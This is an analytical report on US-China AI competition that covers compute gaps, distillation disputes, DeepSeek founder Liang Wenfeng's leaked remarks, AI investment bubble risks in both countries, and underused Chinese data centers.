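The first analysts to write about DeepSeek's release asked why Chinese labs could still make competitive models. RAND, a US think tank, argued in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any one training run.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argued that national chip totals matter less than whether China can bring enough chips together for one lab. According to the paper, China had enough to match a training run on about 100,000 GPUs, the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and might keep up with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But CSIS expected a single frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if current trends continued. The delays that Tencent expects after the November rule suggest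 that some Chinese labs are already running into limits.

Newer estimates of the gap in computing power measure different things. Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, compares the two countries' total AI compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a comparison between Huawei and Nvidia, which leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use.

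| Estimate | What it compares | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | A major US lab and DeepSeek | 2 to 3 times |
| Parrack, October 2026 | A leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 times |
| Parrack, October 2026 | The two countries' AI compute | About 9 times |
| Rhodium, December 2026 | US compute and all compute available to Chinese firms | 6 times, rising to between 7 and 12 in 2027 |
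| The Decoder, 2026 | Nvidia's total compute and Huawei's | 25 times in 2026, 50 in 2027 |

Rhodium's estimate of a sixfold US lead in computing power is close to the ratio of US to Chinese spending, which was 5.8 in 2026 by its figures. A reasonable range for the national lead is six to nine times. The gap between individual labs is smaller and matters more for making a frontier model.

Parrack puts the capability gap at only a few months. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to US models seven to ten months older. Both estimates are rough, and Amodei was judging a competitor. A lab can also be close on mathematics but further behind on practical coding, where Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was weakest.

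Amodei's guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year allows a crude comparison of the two gaps. At that rate, a lab with 3.5 times less compute should be able to match today's best model in about 11 months, and a lab with nine times less in about 19 months. If progress is now closer to tenfold a year, those lags shrink to about 6.5 and 11.5 months. A lag of a few months is shorter than any of these, so Chinese labs must either be unusually efficient or be getting help that the compute estimates don't capture.

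Extra compute increases the capacity to serve users more than it speeds up research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments. But he expects nine times the compute to run about nine times as many AI workers. Efficiency has therefore helped China make good models more than it can help it deploy them at American scale, especially since US companies can use the same methods.

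### How much do Chinese labs gain by distillation?

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Copying an ability this way can take far less compute than developing it. Distillation is an ordinary technique when a lab uses its own models, and DeepSeek used it to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of an R1 model. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason, according to Patel and colleagues.

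The dispute is over how much Chinese labs copy from US models without permission. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on this in January 2025, but Anthropic has since cited distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as a main reason for China's progress. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts to collect US models' outputs. It also attributed China's progress to smuggled chips and data centers abroad.

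Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that both large and small Chinese labs used distillation. In a paper on US-China competition in 2028, Anthropic argued that the US could build a commanding lead if it stopped this distillation and tightened chip controls. The company was still pressing for tighter controls in July 2026 (Seth, 2026).

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and none of these statements includes an estimate of how many months of progress labs gain from distillation. Cornelißen partly blamed US labs' countermeasures for the delays at Chinese labs, which is some other evidence that distillation matters. Parrack thinks distillation, together with theft of models and research secrets, could eliminate much or all of the US lead.

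If distillation explains much of why the gap is small, some of China's efficiency depends on heavy US spending, because someone has to train the original model first. A lab can use distillation to catch up cheaply, but it would need to find its own improvements to move ahead. It would also need enough chips to run the resulting model for its users.

### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

Liang's remarks are the closest thing to DeepSeek's own account of how far efficiency can make up for less computing power, but they need some caution. Huxiu took them from a software transcript, edited by AI, that was circulating online. The transcript didn't separate the speakers, and Huxiu had no recording to check it against. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic, according to *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026).

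In the transcript, Liang calls restraint a strategy. He mainly means that DeepSeek gives its models away, charges only enough to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and doesn't chase every business opportunity. He believes this makes the company more likely to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

Liang is restrained in other areas, but DeepSeek intends to make its models as large as its resources allow. He believes in scaling laws and says the company hasn't found the limit of scaling because it doesn't have enough chips. This fits Amodei's argument better than the idea that efficient labs don't need many chips.

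Liang put DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 high-end chips or their equivalent, roughly a tenth of what the US leaders have. Patel and colleagues' earlier estimate of 50,000 chips may be consistent with this, because they thought only about 20,000 of them were H100s or H800s. If the rest were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's computing speed, all 50,000 would equal about 25,000 H100s. On these figures, DeepSeek had added little or no compute in 16 months.

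He also blamed the shortage for China's apparent gap in talent, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Accounts of the leak differ on how far behind he thought China was, with some giving 6 to 18 months and others 12 to 18. He was speaking to potential investors, which gave him a reason to emphasize chips. But a lag of 12 to 18 months is plausible. If costs fall fourfold each year, it corresponds to having a quarter to an eighth as much compute.

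## Is the US buildout a bubble, and does China avoid one?

People who call the AI buildout a bubble may mean that the data centers will never earn back their cost, that investors have overpriced shares by assuming they will, or that companies have borrowed so much that their losses would spread to lenders. A country can have one of these problems without the others. China has spent less than the US, but it has still built data centers that stand idle and had a crash in technology shares.

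### The case that it is a bubble

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue AI spending would have to produce. He started with Nvidia's expected data-center sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips are about half the cost of a data center. He doubled again because the businesses renting the computing power need a profit margin too, which brought the total to $600 billion, far more than the industry was earning. US data-center investment is now around $800 billion a year. This figure already includes buildings and power equipment, so only Cahn's second doubling applies, and the data centers paid for in 2026 would need to produce $1.6 trillion of revenue over their working lives.

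Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, doubted that same month that AI would ever do anything valuable enough to justify the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to spend. He argued that AI was an expensive way to do low-cost work, unlike the internet, which had replaced expensive ways of doing things. He still advised investors to keep their shares in the equipment suppliers, because bubbles can last a long time.

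Part of Covello's objection no longer holds, because customers have since shown that they think AI is worth paying for. Stan reports that all of China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report. Those two labs therefore take in more than $100 billion a year, though this doesn't show that they make a profit.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticized the hyperscalers' accounting in November 2025. Companies depreciate an asset by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. The hyperscalers assumed AI chips would be useful for five or six years, but Burry thought they would last only two or three because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and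 2028. Burry had bought options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell, and later that month he compared Nvidia to Cisco, the network-equipment maker at the center of the dot-com boom.

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips, and they bring in $20 billion a year after running costs.

| | Written off over six years | Written off over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $10 billion | $20 billion |
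| Profit per year | $10 billion | Zero |
| Value left on the books after three years | $30 billion | Zero |

The company pays the same $60 billion up front in both cases. But if it spread the cost over six years and the chips are worthless after three, it has overstated its profit by $10 billion a year and must write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

The example assumes that the chips pay for themselves in three years, which is close to industry estimates. In an article by the Chinese fund manager Harvest Fund, published by 金融界, the finance chief of a leading cloud company puts the payback period at about three years. The article also cites a similar Morgan Stanley estimate for Chinese cloud companies. At that rate, a chip makes a profit only if it keeps working after the third year. Nvidia replied to Burry that chips it released in 2020 were still in heavy use. The hyperscalers disagree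 about how long servers last. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half.

Critics also object to circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to its own customer. The best-known case is Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend heavily on Nvidia chips. In a smaller case in 2026, the chipmaker Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants (rights to buy Qualcomm shares) worth $4 billion as part of a deal for up to $60 billion of server chips, 金融界 reports. Such deals can make sense for both sides, but sales then depend partly on the supplier's own money, which makes them weaker evidence of what customers would pay without it. A fall in one company's shares can also hurt the other.

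### The US companies' reply

The heads of the large US companies mostly argue that building too little would be worse than building too much. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being late to superintelligence was higher.

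They also say they can't supply all the computing power customers want. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that his problem was a shortage of electricity and finished buildings, and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in early 2026 that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it.

None of this rules out a bubble, as some of the executives acknowledge. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and Pichai told the BBC that November that the boom had "elements of irrationality." Zuckerberg's argument is about what is best for Meta, but if every company reasons the same way, together they can build more than customers will pay for. Strong demand doesn't guarantee good profits either. ANI's *China Poised to Win AI Race Despite Chip Market Volatility*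 (2026) reports that Jefferies expects demand for compute to keep growing but thinks AI may come to resemble the airline business, in which many companies compete and none takes the whole market.

### US revenue, cash flow and debt in 2026

Cloud sales support the companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had combined cloud revenue of $106.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 43% from a year earlier and the fastest growth since 2020, according to figures from the research firm Digitimes, reported by 金融界. Google's cloud revenue grew 82%, Amazon's 37% and Microsoft's 32%, and all three had operating margins above 35%, according to 中财网's *AI正循环验证下云计算量价齐升与估值修复* (2026).

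In a rough calculation, whether new cloud revenue covers the cost of the buildout depends on Burry's question of how long the assets last. The three companies' cloud revenue was running about $128 billion a year higher than twelve months earlier. The four biggest spenders' 2025 capex of $410 billion costs $68 billion a year if the assets last six years, which the extra revenue easily covers, and $137 billion if they last three, which it falls just short of covering. Digitimes expects the four to spend $745 billion in 2026, which would cost $124 billion a year over six years or $248 billion over three. If cloud revenue grows another 43%, it will add about $183 billion, which is again enough for six years but not for three.

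The comparison makes the buildout look worse by including spending on Meta's data centers and Amazon's warehouses, which bring in no cloud revenue. But it also leaves out the cost of electricity and staff and counts cloud growth that has nothing to do with AI, both of which make the buildout look better. Some of the revenue also comes from AI labs that are spending investors' money.

Cash flow looks much worse. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was $191 billion in 2025 and only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, about 85% below half the 2025 total. The companies borrowed to make up the difference, mostly by selling long-term bonds. They raised a net $163 billion from debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

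They have also committed to a lot of rent. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts $1.3 trillion of data-center leases signed in 2026 by mid-October, and forecasts that builders will deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027 from just 40 campuses. That would make it harder for the cloud companies to hold back supply if demand weakened.

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." In *AI capital expenditure spawns $3.5 trillion in financing requirements*, the Chinese investment bank CICC describes one way losses could spread through US banks. CICC reports that these banks' loans to other financial firms grew about 25% in the year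 to June 2026, and that AI was an important reason. Banks book much of their income while a project is being financed and built, but find out only later whether the borrower can repay.

CICC expects about $28 billion of the cloud companies' bonds to mature each year from 2027 to 2032. That is 60% more than in 2024 to 2026, but small compared with what these companies earn. The debt is therefore more dangerous for weaker borrowers, such as developers that depend on a single tenant, than for Microsoft or Alphabet. The evidence so far points to strong, real demand and growing financial risk, but it can't show whether the chips bought in 2026 will still earn money in 2030.

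### The same tests for China

In December 2025, UBS Securities thought an AI bubble in China was unlikely. Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* reports UBS figures showing that big Chinese cloud companies were putting 50% of their operating cash flow into capex, compared with 71% for their US counterparts. UBS also saw no sign of circular financing.

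By mid-2026 the leading Chinese companies were spending more than their operating cash flow. Rhodium puts the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow was negative at all three companies in the second quarter, for the first time on record, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Part of the decline was due to timing, because Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related payments in advance that quarter. Without those payments, the three companies' combined free cash flow for the half-year would have been about 35 billion yuan, still less than half the pace of 2025.

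UBS's other point has also weakened. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu back several of China's top AI labs, and Rhodium describes such labs as major buyers of the hyperscalers' computing power. Some of the money the hyperscalers invest therefore returns to them as revenue, as in the US, though the sums are much smaller in China.

Chinese AI also earns less for each dollar of investment. The $10.7 billion that Chinese models bring in is less than 8% of the capex Rhodium expects in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is about 13% of US data-center investment. Neither ratio measures the return on the spending, since data centers last for years and are also used for other work. Morgan Stanley's estimates of return on invested capital show a similar gap, with 13% to 20% for Chinese cloud companies and 25% to 50% for US ones. The bank attributes the gap to the higher cost of server hardware in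 China.

Jefferies disagrees that the Chinese companies are in more danger. It argues that most top US models are closed, so cloud companies sell access to them and must recover their capex through cloud sales. Tencent and Alibaba can also recover theirs through advertising and shopping. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also have huge advertising or shopping businesses. Any extra income from ads and shopping would appear in the Chinese companies' operating cash flow, yet their free cash flow still turned negative. Rhodium adds that Tencent's and Alibaba's advertising and shopping businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth is slowing.

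The clearest difference is the source of funding. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales, and Rhodium found that they had not yet turned to bonds. Moody's expects their smaller revenue to make them more reliant on debt, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan in September is consistent with that expectation. In August, Alibaba instead planned to sell HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares, and its share price fell more than 8%, according to a Caixin headline.

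Private investors put much less money into AI in China than in the US, $12.4 billion compared with $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stan. DeepSeek has been raising money to keep its staff and pay for better models, but several people told Caixin that the round was closed to foreign investors (Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*). Rhodium expects government money to go mainly to chips rather than the leading labs. Its partner Logan Wright told the New York Times that limits on financing "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than limits on chips.

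Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because it never has to pay the money back. But investors may stop buying, as many in China have. The STAR 50, an index of mainland technology companies with many AI and chip firms, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Stan puts the fall at 43% between late July and late November. The chip designers MetaX and Moore Threads had lost half their value since July. The US Nasdaq was only 6% below its record in late October.

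Even after the fall, STAR 50 companies traded at around 100 times their past year's earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100. AsiaOne found no single cause, but traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of US bans on Chinese equipment. Small investors who had bought shares in suppliers took most of the losses. One Hong Kong fund manager expected the fall to stop many companies from listing. So low capex did not prevent a bubble in Chinese shares, though it may have limited the debt behind it.

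### Why are so many Chinese data centers idle?

China also has data centers that may never earn back their cost, and most of the money at risk belongs to local governments. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute," a program to serve the rich eastern cities from data centers in the west, where land and power are cheap. The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), justified it by saying that electricity could be 70% of a data center's operating costs. But *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* cites an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. Chips and construction cost far more, so building where power is cheap saves little.

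Remote sites have other drawbacks. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that many lacked the fiber-optic cables to move large amounts of data and struggled to find skilled workers and local customers. Distance matters less for training than for inference, where users are waiting for an answer. The program aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and many western sites missed that target.

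Local officials had reason to build anyway because their superiors judge them on the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power, all of which look good before any customers arrive (赛格大道, 2026, *全国500座智算中心*). Companies, by contrast, care about how many hours the chips are in use and what each answer costs. State-backed firms and real-estate speculators also joined in, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Nongshang Environment, originally a landscaping company, stopped all work on a computing center in Guangzhou in early 2026 after running out of money.

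Many of these builders also bought the wrong chips. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, wrote on November 25, 2026 that local government companies had bought low- and mid-range chips that weren't powerful enough for large models, according to 金融界. Moving software onto those chips is difficult and expensive. The paper warned that failed projects could burden local governments with debt and even cause financial trouble.

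Estimates of how much capacity is in use are all low, but none is very reliable.

| Estimate | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% of new capacity unused | Early 2025 | Reports relayed by MIT Technology Review |
| 20% to 30% used | July 2025 | Four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| 36.8% used | 2025 | A state research institute: 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion chip-hours |
| About 30% used | 2026 | A research arm of the server maker Inspur |

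"Used" can mean different things. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes between chips that are installed, assigned to a customer and doing useful work (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). A data center could have most of its chips installed and assigned but few doing useful work. National averages also hide large differences between operators. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, says that hardly a chip in its cloud is idle.

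Beijing began tightening approvals in early 2025. Reuters (2025) reported that the NDRC had banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and applied stricter checks to projects planned after March 20. The commission wanted developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power and would reach a minimum level of use. Developers had canceled more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The industry ministry was also working with the three state telecom carriers on a national network to sell spare computing power, with standard connections nationwide by 2028. That will be hard because the centers use different chips that don't easily work together. Connecting weak chips to a network also won't make them suitable for training large models.

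The new rules haven't stopped the building. Nearly 400 more AI computing centers were under construction or planned in June 2026. The following month Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park (Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). Beijing also still wants data centers in the west, now partly to use surplus wind and solar power, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary on the new five-year plan.

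Some of this construction makes sense even though China has empty data centers, because it is also short of AI capacity. Everlyn and colleagues trace this mismatch to the industry's history. Chinese operators, mainly telecom carriers, built for many small customers, while US operators had long built huge campuses for a few large ones. AI companies need huge campuses filled with advanced chips, and can't make much use of a half-empty building designed for ordinary servers.

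A good inland site can still find customers. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes an 800-megawatt campus in Ulanqab, a city fairly close to Beijing. The developer finished the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of US costs, and is building all four phases to order for two internet giants, which agreed before construction to use the buildings. The NDRC now wants all other projects to secure customers in advance too.
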